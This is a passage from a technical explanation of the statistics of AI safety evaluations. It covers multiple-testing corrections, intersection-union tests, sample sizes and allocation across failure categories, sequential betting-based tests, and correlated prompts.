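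Syed and Yasaei found that testing from the lowest alarm threshold upwards would have stopped at the first step in 15 of 18 runs. The lowest threshold silenced no alarms, so there was no data and the upper bound was 100%. For the same reason, a category with few test cases should not come early in the order, even if the evaluator expects it to be safe. Fixed-order testing makes most sense when earlier results give good grounds for the order.

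### Is Bonferroni too conservative?

Hiltunen and Rho (2026) call the Bonferroni correction "notorious for its low power when tests are dependent" in *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability*. Whether this matters for a safety evaluation depends on what the evaluator wants to publish and on whether the categories overlap.

For separate, independently tested categories, no other method that treats the categories alike could give noticeably tighter bounds than the correction does. Suppose all twelve true failure rates are just above 0.91%. Each bound is then too low only if its category shows no failures, which happens one time in 240. The chance that at least one of the twelve is too low is 4.9%, so the correction already uses nearly all of the 5% allowance.

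Certificates leave more room because only a category at or above the limit can receive a false one. Hemerik shows that Bonferroni's family-wise error rate is at most α times the share of such categories. If two of the twelve are bad, the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.83%. Holm's and Hochberg's procedures make use of some of this slack. (A single claim that all categories are below the limit needs no correction at all, for reasons that the next section explains.)

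Failure counts are whole numbers, which creates more slack. *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (2017) proposes a modified Bonferroni method that adds up the actual chances of a false certificate instead of assuming that each category uses its full share. If the evaluator adds ten small categories, with 200 prompts each, to the original twelve, ordinary Bonferroni divides by 22. The threshold falls to 0.0023, and even the clean categories with 600 prompts narrowly miss it. The modified method still certifies the six clean categories, because a category with 200 prompts has a p-value of at least 0.13 and so can't earn a certificate or add to the risk of a false one. The method doesn't help in the original example, because a threshold lenient enough to allow one failure in every category would raise the total risk to about 20%.

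The gains in practice seem modest. Schultzberg compared the methods in a simulation study and on data from 1,296 Spotify experiments. Holm's procedure and Hommel's related, more powerful procedure raised the share of experiments that led to a product change by about 4 to 5 percentage points when the correction covered only the measures meant to improve. The gain was close to zero when few measures had really changed. These were product experiments, so the figures may not apply to safety tests, where most categories might pass easily and Holm's procedure would then help more.

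The complaint is strongest for overlapping groups. If an evaluator lists the same group twice under different names, both bounds hold or both fail, but Bonferroni still divides the error allowance between them as if they were separate risks. *On Asymptotic Behaviors of Stepwise Multiple Testing Procedures* (2022) shows that for normally distributed tests that all have the same positive correlation, Bonferroni's actual family-wise error rate approaches zero as the number of tests grows, so almost all of the 5% allowance goes unused. Resampling methods can recover some of it by estimating from the data how correlated the groups' results are.

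## When can every category be certified without a correction?

An evaluator can test each category at the full 5% level, with no correction, if the only conclusion they might draw is that every category is below its limit. If any category fails its test, they conclude nothing about the others. No correction is needed because the evaluator makes only one claim, whereas Bonferroni bounds divide the 5% among twelve.

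The null hypothesis is that at least one category has a failure rate at or above its limit. The evaluator rejects it only if every category passes the ordinary test at the 5% level. In the twelve-category example, a category passes if it has at most one failure in 600 prompts. Three categories had more, so the system does not pass.

To prove that this is safe, suppose the claim is false, so that some category *b* is really at or above its limit. The system can pass overall only if *b* passes, which gives

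$$P(\text{all categories pass})\le P(b\text{ passes})\le 5\%$$

The other eleven categories can only make a false pass less likely. The proof works no matter how the categories' results are related, and each category can have its own limit and number of prompts. A weapons category could have a limit of 0.1%, which takes at least 2,995 prompts, while the others keep a limit of 1%.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The claim is an intersection because every category must be below its limit, and the null hypothesis is a union because one bad category is enough to make it true. The standard reference is a 1982 paper by Roger Berger, which first appeared as a technical report. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) considers a buyer who must decide whether a product meets several standards at once. Its example is upholstery fabric, which has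 nine standards for properties such as strength, colorfastness and flammability. Some measurements are continuous, some are pass-or-fail and some are probably correlated. A realistic joint model would therefore be very hard to build, but the test doesn't need one because it checks each standard separately.

Berger also shows that a false pass is most likely when one category is exactly at its limit and all the others have very low failure rates. The result then depends on that one category, so the chance of a false pass is the same as in a single test, 1.7% in the twelve-category example. If two categories had true failure rates of 1%, both would have to pass by luck, and the chance of a false pass would be 0.03%.

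Drug regulators use the same logic. To prove that a generic drug is bioequivalent to the original, a company has to show that the ratio of the two drugs' average measurements is above 80% and below 125%. It tests each limit at the 5% level, and both tests must succeed. In practice, the company checks that a 90% confidence interval for the ratio lies inside the range, since such an interval leaves 5% on each side. The FDA treats some trials with several main outcomes in the same way. For example, a migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, and neither test needs a correction.

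The evaluator can also report the largest of the separate p-values as a single p-value for the whole claim. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022), which deals with machine learning systems that must satisfy several limits at once, proves that this is valid. In the twelve-category example, the largest p-value is 0.92, from the category with nine failures.

### One bound for the worst category

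A similar argument gives an upper bound on the highest failure rate in any category. This bound is the largest of the ordinary 95% upper bounds for the individual categories.

To see why this works, let *w* be the category with the highest true failure rate. The evaluator does not know which category this is, but the choice of *w* does not depend on the test results, so the ordinary bound for *w* is too low at most 5% of the time. The largest of the twelve bounds is at least as high as the bound for *w*, so it is also below the true rate of *w* at most 5% of the time. Whenever the largest bound is at least as high as the true rate of *w*, it is at least as high as every other category's true rate too.

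In *Where Does the Union Bound Go?*, De Heide (2026) describes the general principle. If exactly one of several cases is true, a statistician can test each case at the full 5% level, because only one of the tests could reject a true case. Here the cases are "category 1 is the worst", "category 2 is the worst" and so on, with a fixed rule for ties. In *Stepwise Confidence Intervals without Multiplicity Adjustment for Dose Response and Toxicity Studies*, Hsu and Berger (1998) prove the matching result for lower bounds in drug trials. Once every dose has beaten the control by the required margin, the smallest of the uncorrected lower bounds is a valid lower bound on the benefit of every dose.

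If each of the twelve categories had no failures in its 600 prompts, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that every failure rate is below 0.50%. With a Bonferroni correction, the bound would be 0.91%.

Both methods end with twelve statements that hold together, but a Bonferroni bound depends only on its own category's results, while the common bound depends on the results of all twelve. Suppose every true rate is 0.6%. A given category then has no failures 2.7% of the time. If the evaluator gave each category with no failures a separate bound of 0.50%, at least one of these bounds would be wrong in 28% of tests. The common bound falls to 0.50% only if all twelve categories have no failures, which almost never happens at this failure rate.

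With the example's actual counts, the common bound is 2.60%, set by the category with nine failures. Bonferroni gives that category a weaker bound of 3.35%. But the other eleven categories also get 2.60% under the common bound, while Bonferroni gives the six with no failures 0.91%. The evaluator has to choose a method before seeing the results, because someone who computes both and publishes whichever looks better could be wrong up to 10% of the time.

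The common bound also doesn't establish which category is the worst. To show that the category with nine failures has the highest true rate, the evaluator would have to compare it with each of the other eleven, and de Heide shows that the usual proofs for such comparisons reintroduce the union bound.

### The chance that a good system passes

Requiring every category to pass makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% in every category, a tenth of the limit. With 600 prompts per category and at most one failure allowed in each, a category has an 87.8% chance of passing. If the categories' results are independent, the chance that all twelve pass is only 0.878¹² ≈ 21%.

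Certifying all twelve categories with Bonferroni would be even harder. It would require zero failures in every category, which would happen in fewer than one in a thousand tests of this system.

Requiring every test to pass also makes success less likely in other fields. The FDA notes that if two independent outcomes each have an 80% chance of success, both succeed only 64% of the time, and it advises companies to think carefully before requiring more than two. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule for releasing a change to its product. At least one measure of success must improve, which requires a correction because there are several ways to succeed. All the "guardrail" measures must also stay within a tolerated margin, which requires no correction. But ten independent guardrails, each with an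 80% chance of passing, would all pass less than 11% of the time.

The remedy is to run more prompts and allow more failures. In quality engineering, an acceptance plan specifies a sample size and the number of failures permitted. For a failure-rate limit of 1%, the table gives the smallest sample that keeps the chance of a false pass to at most 5%. The last two columns assume a true failure rate of 0.1% in all twelve categories.

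| Failures allowed per category | Prompts per category | Prompts in total | Chance that one category passes | Chance that all twelve pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3,588 | 74.1% | 3% |
| 1 | 473 | 5,676 | 91.8% | 36% |
| 2 | 628 | 7,536 | 97.4% | 73% |
| 3 | 773 | 9,276 | 99.2% | 91% |
| 4 | 913 | 10,956 | 99.8% | 97% |

In the twelve-category example, 600 prompts per category allow only one failure, the same number as 473 prompts. The extra 127 prompts only add opportunities to fail, so the chance of passing drops from 36% to 21%. Another 28 prompts per category would allow a second failure and raise the chance to 73%. Similarly, allowing four failures in 1,000 prompts gives a 96% chance, slightly lower than allowing four in 913.

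### Choosing the sample size and the permitted failures

Schultzberg and colleagues give a simple rule for designing such a test. If a good system should fail the overall test with probability at most β, then each of the *K* categories should miss with probability at most β/*K*. By the union bound, the chances of a miss then add up to at most β. The correction has therefore moved from the risk of passing a bad system to the risk of failing a good one. An evaluator can apply it in four steps:

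1. Choose a failure rate that a good system should achieve in each category, such as 0.1%.
2. Choose how often such a system should pass overall. For 95%, β is 5%, so each of twelve categories must pass at least 99.58% of the time.
3. For each permitted number of failures, find the smallest sample in which a system exactly at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time.
4. Take the first of these plans that gives the good system its required chance of passing.

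In the table, allowing three failures gives only 99.2%, which is too low, so the evaluator needs 913 prompts per category and can allow four failures. To certify all twelve categories with Bonferroni and a similar chance of success, the evaluator would need about 1,440 prompts per category and could allow five failures. Making only the single claim therefore takes over a third fewer prompts.

The first step matters most, because a system that is slightly worse than the evaluator assumed can have a much lower chance of passing. If the system fails 0.2% of the time in every category, it passes the 913-prompt plan only 63% of the time. Restoring the chance of passing to 96% would take about 1,450 prompts per category, with eight failures allowed. A single weak category can reduce the chance of passing just as much. If eleven categories fail 0.1% of the time and one fails 0.5% of the time, which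 is still half the limit, the system passes only about half the time.

A category with fewer than 299 prompts can't pass at a 1% limit. With a Bonferroni correction, only that category would go without a certificate, but without the correction, none of the others can be certified either. An evaluator who can't collect enough prompts in a category therefore has to leave it out of the claim before testing starts.

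### Could each test be more lenient?

Some statisticians have suggested relaxing the 5% level in each category to recover the lost chance of passing. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, point out that two independent tests at the 2.5% level would both succeed by mistake only 0.0625% of the time. Testing each at 15.8% would raise the combined rate to 2.5% and make it much easier for an effective drug to succeed. They add that the right adjustment depends on how the tests are related. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) also mentions a proposal to raise the level of each test for the same reason.

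The calculation assumes that the drug fails on both outcomes. If it works on only one, which is Berger's worst case, the relaxed test approves it by mistake up to 15.8% of the time. For twelve categories, the equivalent level would be 78% in each. An evaluator could then allow seven failures in 600 prompts, an observed rate of 1.17%, which is above the limit. A system with one category at 1% and no failures elsewhere would pass about three times in four. The FDA says that raising the level is "not acceptable", since it weakens the evidence on each outcome that matters. A safety evaluator has the same reason to refuse, because testing by category should catch a system that is good in eleven categories and bad in one.

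### After one category fails

Nine categories in the twelve-category example have p-values below 5%, but the intersection-union test doesn't allow the evaluator to certify just those nine. Its error rate stays at 5% only because the evaluator certifies nothing if any category fails. If the evaluator keeps the categories that passed, each is again a separate chance of a false certificate, as with any set of uncorrected tests. Dropping the failed categories and announcing that "all nine" passed is the same mistake, because the evaluator used the results to choose which categories the claim covers.

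The clean categories do not get a common bound of 0.50% either. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) study a closely related problem in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*. They want a single upper bound on the probabilities of all events that never appeared in the sample, and they warn against correcting only for the number of such events.

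If every true failure rate in the twelve-category setup is 0.51%, exactly one category has no failures in about a third of tests. An evaluator who corrects for only that category would give it a bound of 0.50%, which is too low. Correcting for all twelve would be safe. Colombi and colleagues develop bounds that adapt to the data and can improve on the full correction in large samples, but they prove that no valid method can avoid a correction that grows with the logarithm of the number of clean categories.

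An evaluator who wants a fallback in case some category misses has to choose it in advance. One option is Hochberg's procedure, whose first step is the intersection-union test of the overall claim at the full 5% level. If that test fails, the procedure can still certify some categories, as it does for six in the twelve-category example. This approach is valid only if the categories' results meet the conditions for Hochberg's procedure.

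## How many tests does each category need?

At a 1% limit, a category with no failures needs 299 prompts if the evaluator will only make one claim about all categories together, and 546 if each of twelve categories gets its own bound. Dividing the categories more finely raises the cost in two ways: the correction grows, and the same tests have to cover more categories. Suppose that 7,200 prompts produce no failures at all and the evaluator divides them evenly:

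| Categories | Prompts in each | Bound for each on its own | Bound with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 600 | 0.50% | 0.91% |
| 48 | 150 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 112 | 64 | 4.6% | 11% |
| 300 | 24 | 11.7% | 30% |

Splitting the data among more categories raises the bounds more than the correction does. Going from 12 categories to 300 makes the uncorrected bound more than 23 times as high. The correction grows only with the logarithm of the number of categories, and it multiplies the bound by 1.8 with 12 categories and by 2.6 with 300. With 300 categories, the bound is 11.7% even without the correction. Getting all 300 corrected bounds below 1% would take 866 prompts with no failures in each category, or about 260,000 in total.

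### Combinations of attributes

Combining attributes quickly increases the number of categories, because each attribute multiplies the total by its number of possible values. The tests of Claude Opus 5 had 112 combinations of policy area and language. Adding five age bands would make 560, and 7,200 prompts would leave about 13 for each.

The problem is worse with data about people because real groups differ in size. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use hospital records of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and only 6 are Hispanic women over 80. If a system made no mistakes on those six, its failure rate for the group could still be as high as 39%. Dividing the patients by gender, age and ethnicity gives 32 groups. Eight of them have fewer than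 ten patients, and nearly half have fewer than 25. Evaluators often leave such groups out or merge them into "other", which can hide the harms that a breakdown by group should reveal. Herlihy and colleagues instead use evidence from related groups, which requires further assumptions.

Even a very large dataset can have too few records for some groups. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, used records of more than 250,000 intensive-care admissions to see where two models for predicting hospital deaths disagreed. The final test had about 50,000 admissions available and covered 158 groups fixed in advance. In nine groups, the gap between the models was distinguishable from a preset minimum, but only one of the nine, patients with a heart diagnosis, also had enough data for the result to count as adequately supported.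 Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest estimated vulnerability, but there were too few of them to support a conclusion.

### Finding cases from rare groups

An evaluator who draws test cases at random from real use gets very few from a rare group. If a group makes up 0.1% of use, a random sample of about 546,000 cases will contain 546 from the group on average, so about half of such samples would fall short. To have a 95% chance of finding at least 546, the evaluator would need about 585,000 cases.

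Stratified sampling avoids this waste. The evaluator divides the population into categories, called strata, and draws a chosen number of cases at random from each. To do this, the evaluator needs a way to identify a case's category before running the test, such as a language setting or a topic label. The cases must also be a fair sample of the category. Writing 546 new prompts for a category takes less work than searching through real requests, but the bound then applies only to the kind of prompts the author wrote.

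The combined results no longer show the overall failure rate, because rare groups are now overrepresented. The evaluator can recover it by weighting each group's observed rate by its share *w*:

$$\hat R=\sum_g w_g\frac{k_g}{n_g}$$

Here *k* is the number of failures in the group and *n* is the number of tests. Suppose the evaluator finds 11 failures in 546 tests from the rare group and one failure in 546 tests from everybody else. The raw rate is 12 in 1,092, or 1.1%. The weighted rate is 0.18%, because the rare group has a weight of only one thousandth.

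However, the overall estimate has become less precise because it now depends almost entirely on the 546 cases from the majority, although the evaluator ran twice as many tests.

### Dividing a fixed budget

An evaluator with a fixed number of tests has to choose between a precise average and useful bounds for small categories. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives two common rules from one calculation. Suppose we want to minimize an uncertainty that is the sum of *a*/*n* over all categories, where *n* is the number of tests in a category and *a* is a constant for that category. When the tests are divided in the best way, moving one test to another category doesn't reduce the sum, so *a*/*n*² must be the same for every category. This means *n* should be proportional to √*a*.

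For the variance of the overall failure rate, *a* is *w*²*r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the category's failure rate. This gives

$$n_g\propto w_g\sqrt{r_g(1-r_g)}$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper. If the evaluator has no information about the failure rates and uses a bound that does not depend on them, *a* is *w*², and the number of tests in each category should be proportional to its share.

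For example, an evaluator might have 7,200 tests and four categories: medical advice with an 80% share, self-harm with 15%, fraud with 4.9% and weapons with 0.1%. The evaluator expects a failure rate of 0.5% for fraud and 0.1% for each of the others. The overall rate would be about 0.12%, and the last column shows its standard error.

| Rule | Medical | Self-harm | Fraud | Weapons | Standard error, in percentage points |
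|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to share | 5,760 | 1,080 | 353 | 7 | 0.041 |
| Neyman allocation | 5,432 | 1,019 | 742 | 7 | 0.039 |
| Equal | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0.061 |
| Proportional to *r*(1 − *r*) | 902 | 902 | 4,493 | 902 | 0.086 |
| By severity | 554 | 554 | 554 | 5,538 | 0.110 |

The two rules that work best for estimating the average give weapons seven tests. If there were no failures in those seven, the corrected bound would be 47%. Dividing the tests equally among categories lowers the weapons bound to 0.24% but makes the standard error of the average about 50% larger.

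Neyman allocation improves only slightly on proportional allocation here. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) also found modest gains in two applications, even using the true variances, which are unknown in practice. It recommends proportional allocation as the default, but the goal there is a good overall estimate.

A category with a higher failure rate is harder to certify, so dividing tests equally isn't always best for the individual categories. With a 1% limit and a correction for four categories, a fraud category with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 46% chance of being certified with 1,800 tests and about a 95% chance with 4,493. The larger number comes from a rule in *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2026), which gives each group tests in proportion to its variance,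 regardless of its share of the population. This division minimizes the widest confidence interval in any group instead of the error of the average.

An evaluator can account for severity by setting stricter limits for more severe categories. In the table, the evaluator sets a limit of 0.1% for weapons and 1% for the others, and divides the tests in inverse proportion to the limits. With no failures, weapons needs 4,380 tests and each of the others needs 437, so all four categories could be certified. The evaluator can also weight each failure by its severity. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) studies forecasting models that weight errors on a rare class more heavily, by exactly the factor that makes up for its rarity. This weighting changes the best division from proportional to equal when results vary equally within the two classes.

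Survey statisticians face the same conflict when they want accurate estimates for both a country and its regions. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* contrasts Neyman allocation, which favors accuracy in the national estimate, with Bankier's allocation, which favors accuracy in the regional estimates on average. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* describes a compromise by Longford that weights each region's error by its population raised to a power between 0 and 2. Applying a power of 1 to the four categories would raise weapons from 7 tests to 126, but the corrected bound for weapons would still be 3.4%.

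This kind of compromise does not guarantee that any particular category gets enough tests. *More with Less* (2026) makes this criticism of Neyman allocation in official statistics and prefers Bethel's method, which finds the cheapest sample that meets a precision target for every region. The equivalent for a safety evaluation is to work out how many tests each category needs for its own limit, add them up, and use any remaining tests to improve the estimate of the average.

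### Testing more where the results look bad

Evaluators rarely know the failure rates in advance, so they could start with a few tests in every category and then concentrate on the categories that look bad. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) allocates repeated runs of a model in this way. On two benchmarks of agents carrying out tasks, it reached its estimates with 43–44% fewer runs than an even division needed. It gained little on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the model refused nearly all of them. The gain will often be small on safety tests with very few failures.

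Observed failure rates are also a poor guide when failures are rare. Six categories in the twelve-category example have no failures, so their estimated variance is zero, and a rule based on that estimate would give them no more tests. *TS-Neyman* (2026) learns the variances during testing and draws plausible values for them from a probability distribution, which allows for failures not yet observed.

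Ordinary bounds fail when the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop testing. Suppose a category's true failure rate is exactly 1%, and the evaluator checks after 299, 473, 628, 773 and 913 prompts, stopping as soon as the ordinary 95% bound is below 1%. Each check on its own has at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying that the rate is below 1%, but the chance that this happens at one of the five checks is 11.8%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that an evaluator who keeps checking forever is certain to reach a false conclusion eventually.

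One repair is to fix the number of checks and divide the 5% among them. A more flexible repair treats the test as a series of bets:

1. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the failure rate is 0.1%, against the null hypothesis that it is 1% or more.
2. Each prompt that the system passes multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each failure multiplies it by 0.1.
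3. The evaluator issues a certificate if the money ever reaches 20.

If the true failure rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.009 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the game is fair. At any higher rate, the evaluator loses on average. According to Ville's inequality, a player who starts a fair or losing game with one unit and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The evaluator can safely stop at any time because this limit applies to the whole game, however long it runs. Statisticians call the running total an e-process.

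The certificate takes 332 prompts instead of 299 with no failures, and 587 instead of 473 with one failure. In return, the evaluator can continue after bad luck or stop early after good luck. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% needs about 445 prompts on average. The evaluator must choose which failure rate to bet on before testing starts, and these figures use 0.1%. Betting on a rate of zero would require only 299 clean prompts, but a single failure would then make certification impossible, however many clean prompts followed.

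Playing the same game against other limits gives an upper bound that remains valid whenever the evaluator stops testing. Statisticians call a series of such bounds a confidence sequence. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967. The evaluator can also run a separate game in each category and use all past results to choose which category to test next. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) relies on this property to compare several options and stop once the best is clear.

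For twelve categories, the Bonferroni correction raises the target from 20 to 240. If the evaluator had planned the twelve-category example this way from the start, the position after 600 prompts in each category would be:

| Failures | Number of categories | Money after 600 prompts | Further clean prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 228 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 23 | 262 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 517 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.22 | 772 |
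| 9 | 1 | 0.0000002 | 2,305 |

At this point, betting has certified no categories, while the ordinary corrected bounds would have certified six. But with those bounds, the evaluator cannot add prompts to the categories that missed and recalculate. With betting, about 2,100 more prompts without a failure would certify every category except the one with nine failures. Each additional failure would raise the number of prompts needed by about 255.

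Testers can safely choose which *category* to test next, but they must still draw the prompts within it at random. If they pick the prompts that look most likely to fail, the share that fail does not estimate the category's failure rate. For the same reason, Zhou and colleagues say that testers cannot use freely chosen test cases to measure a model's average performance.

### Audits that search for weak groups

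Zhou and colleagues' auditor uses betting to look for any group with at least a 5% share on which the system performs below a threshold, without a list of groups fixed in advance. A program predicts where the system is weak, picks the next cases from there, and updates its predictions after each result. One e-process measures the evidence that such a group exists, and another measures the evidence that the auditor's strategy will not find one.

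In simulations, an auditor that already knew the weak group needed only 15 to 25 cases to show that the system had a problem. In a real test, a language model extracted facts about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, but agreement in the 28 individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The auditing program learned to sample the weak categories more often. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the program sampled it was −0.84.

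These small numbers are enough to find large failures but not to certify low failure rates. Even 25 cases without a failure only give an upper bound of 11.3% on the failure rate. Passing the audit is also weak evidence if the auditor is weak. In the simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often missed the bad group and passed the system. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows that the whole system is robust only if the auditor is sure to find a weak group eventually, and then only as the budget grows without limit.

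Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, estimate the largest gap between groups in a model's average output. Their auditor compares people from different groups and asks only questions that its earlier results don't already answer. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, its error for two groups was 0.0000213, compared with 0.000046 for an earlier active method. In a test where a dishonest model owner could corrupt answers with 40% probability, the error of a more robust version rose only from 0.019 to 0.021.

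The real datasets had two to four groups, so the results provide little evidence about cases with hundreds. A small gap between groups' failure rates is not evidence that a system is safe, since one that fails 10% of the time in every group has a gap of zero.

### Prompts that resemble one another

All the sample sizes in this section so far assume independent prompts. The correction that Kaur applies to prompts from shared templates comes from a short variance calculation. With *m* prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between their results, the number of failures in one template has variance

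$$m\,r(1-r)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

Each prompt contributes *r*(1 − *r*), and its correlation with each of the other *m* − 1 prompts adds ρ*r*(1 − *r*). The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. It is the ratio of the actual variance to the variance with independent cases. Confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026).

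With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 600 prompts in one category of the twelve-category example then provide as much information as about 316 independent prompts. If none of the 600 fails, the usual formula with 316 prompts gives a bound of 0.94%, or 1.7% with the correction for twelve categories.

Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model for the actual bound, in which each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For 60 templates of ten prompts each and no failures, the model gives an upper bound of 0.71%, or 1.3% after correction. The bound loosens less than the design effect suggests, but categories with no failures still lose their certificates. Each would need 79 templates, or 790 prompts, to regain its certificate.

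Correlations in real benchmarks can be much higher than 0.1. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about maintaining industrial equipment, each rule produced about 45 questions with a correlation near 0.9. The design effect was about 40, so the benchmark provided only as much information as 127 to 133 independent questions. Asking the same question repeatedly also produces correlated answers. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided as much information as 407 independent ones.

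Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much precision is lost when test problems share sources by drawing repeated samples from existing results. With 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike than mathematics problems from the same template, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

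An evaluator who sees no failures can't estimate the correlation from the results, because every prompt has the same outcome. Qiu's work suggests estimating it from earlier systems instead. For the programming tasks, results from ten earlier systems predicted the increase in standard deviation for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. The increase varied considerably between individual systems, so an evaluator who uses such a figure should allow for a higher correlation. Writing new templates reduces the problem. With the same correlation of 0.1, 600 prompts from 300 templates, with two prompts each, give about as much information as 545 independent prompts.

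## When is it acceptable for a few certificates to be wrong?

An evaluator with hundreds of categories can save many tests by letting a small share of the certificates be false. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of errors among the claims that researchers make. If *V* is the number of false certificates and *R* is the number issued, the false discovery rate is

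$$\text{FDR}=E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

If an evaluation issues no certificates, its false share counts as zero. A procedure that keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% also keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%, because the false share is zero when no certificate is false and can't exceed one otherwise. The two rates are equal when every category is bad, since every certificate is then false.

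### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

With *K* categories and a false discovery rate of 5%, the procedure works as follows:

1. Sort the categories from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Compare the *i*th p-value with 5% × *i*/*K*.
3. Find the last category in the order whose p-value meets its threshold. Certify it and every category before it.

The table applies this to the twelve-category example and adds the thresholds from Hochberg's procedure for comparison.

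| Position | Failures | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0042 rising to 0.0250 | 0.0042 rising to 0.0071 |
| 7 to 9 | 1 | 0.0170 | 0.0292 rising to 0.0375 | 0.0083 rising to 0.0125 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.0417 | 0.0167 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.0458 | 0.0250 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The last category to meet its threshold is the ninth, so the evaluator certifies nine. Bonferroni, Holm and Hochberg all certify six. The same nine would pass with no correction, but in general the procedure is stricter than using no correction. If the other eleven categories had all shown nine failures, a category with one failure would have had a threshold of 0.0042 and would not have met it.

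The thresholds come from a rough estimate of the share of certificates that are false. If the evaluator certifies every category with a p-value up to some cutoff, it will wrongly certify at most *K* times the cutoff on average. With a cutoff of 0.017, that is at most 0.2 bad categories, or 2.3% of the nine certificates. Raising the cutoff to 0.061 would add a tenth certificate but increase the estimated share to 7.3%. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure issues as many certificates as it can while keeping this share at or below 5%.

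This is not yet a proof, because the evaluator chooses the cutoff after seeing the results. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, give a short one for independent categories. Take one bad category and hold the results of all the others fixed. Those results determine the number of certificates, *k*, that the list would contain if this category were on it. The category gets onto the list only if its p-value is at most 5% × *k*/*K*, and the chance of that is at most 5% × *k*/*K*. It then makes up 1/*k* of the list, so it adds at most 5%/*K* to the expected false share. If *M* categories are bad, then

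$$\text{FDR}\le\frac{M}{K}\times 5\%$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can certify many more categories than family-wise methods. If all twelve categories had a true failure rate of 0.1%, it would certify 10.5 of them on average, and Bonferroni would certify 6.6. In Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations with 32 real effects of varying size, their procedure detected 65% of the effects and Bonferroni detected 42%. They also reanalyzed 15 comparisons of complications and deaths from a trial of two heart attack treatments. Bonferroni and Hochberg's earlier procedure each supported three differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure added a fourth, the reduction in deaths, because its p-value of 0.0095 was below the threshold of 0.013.

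### What the 5% refers to

The 5% limits the average share of false certificates over many repetitions of the whole evaluation, not the share in the list that the evaluator publishes. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* points out that this share can vary even though its average is bounded. A list of nine certificates can't be 5% false, since one false certificate is already 11%.

Suppose four of the twelve categories never fail and the other eight fail exactly 1% of the time. The false discovery rate is then about 2.7%. Most evaluations issue four correct certificates and no false ones, but 13% of all evaluations issue at least one false certificate. In those evaluations, at least a fifth of the certificates issued are false.

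The 5% also doesn't mean that each certificate on the list has a 95% chance of being right. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure never certifies a category with a p-value above 0.05, so a bad category named in advance has at most a 5% chance of being certified, which is the same guarantee an uncorrected test gives. Someone who chooses a category because it appears on the list doesn't get even that guarantee.

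### Categories whose results are related

Benjamini and Yekutieli prove that the procedure also works under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher p-value for a bad category must never make it less likely that the other p-values are high. Only the bad categories must meet this condition, and the good ones may be related to each other in any way. The proofs also cover failure counts, which are whole numbers. The twelve-category example meets the stricter condition of independence because each category has its own prompts.

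For any other kind of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide the 5% by a further factor:

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1K$$

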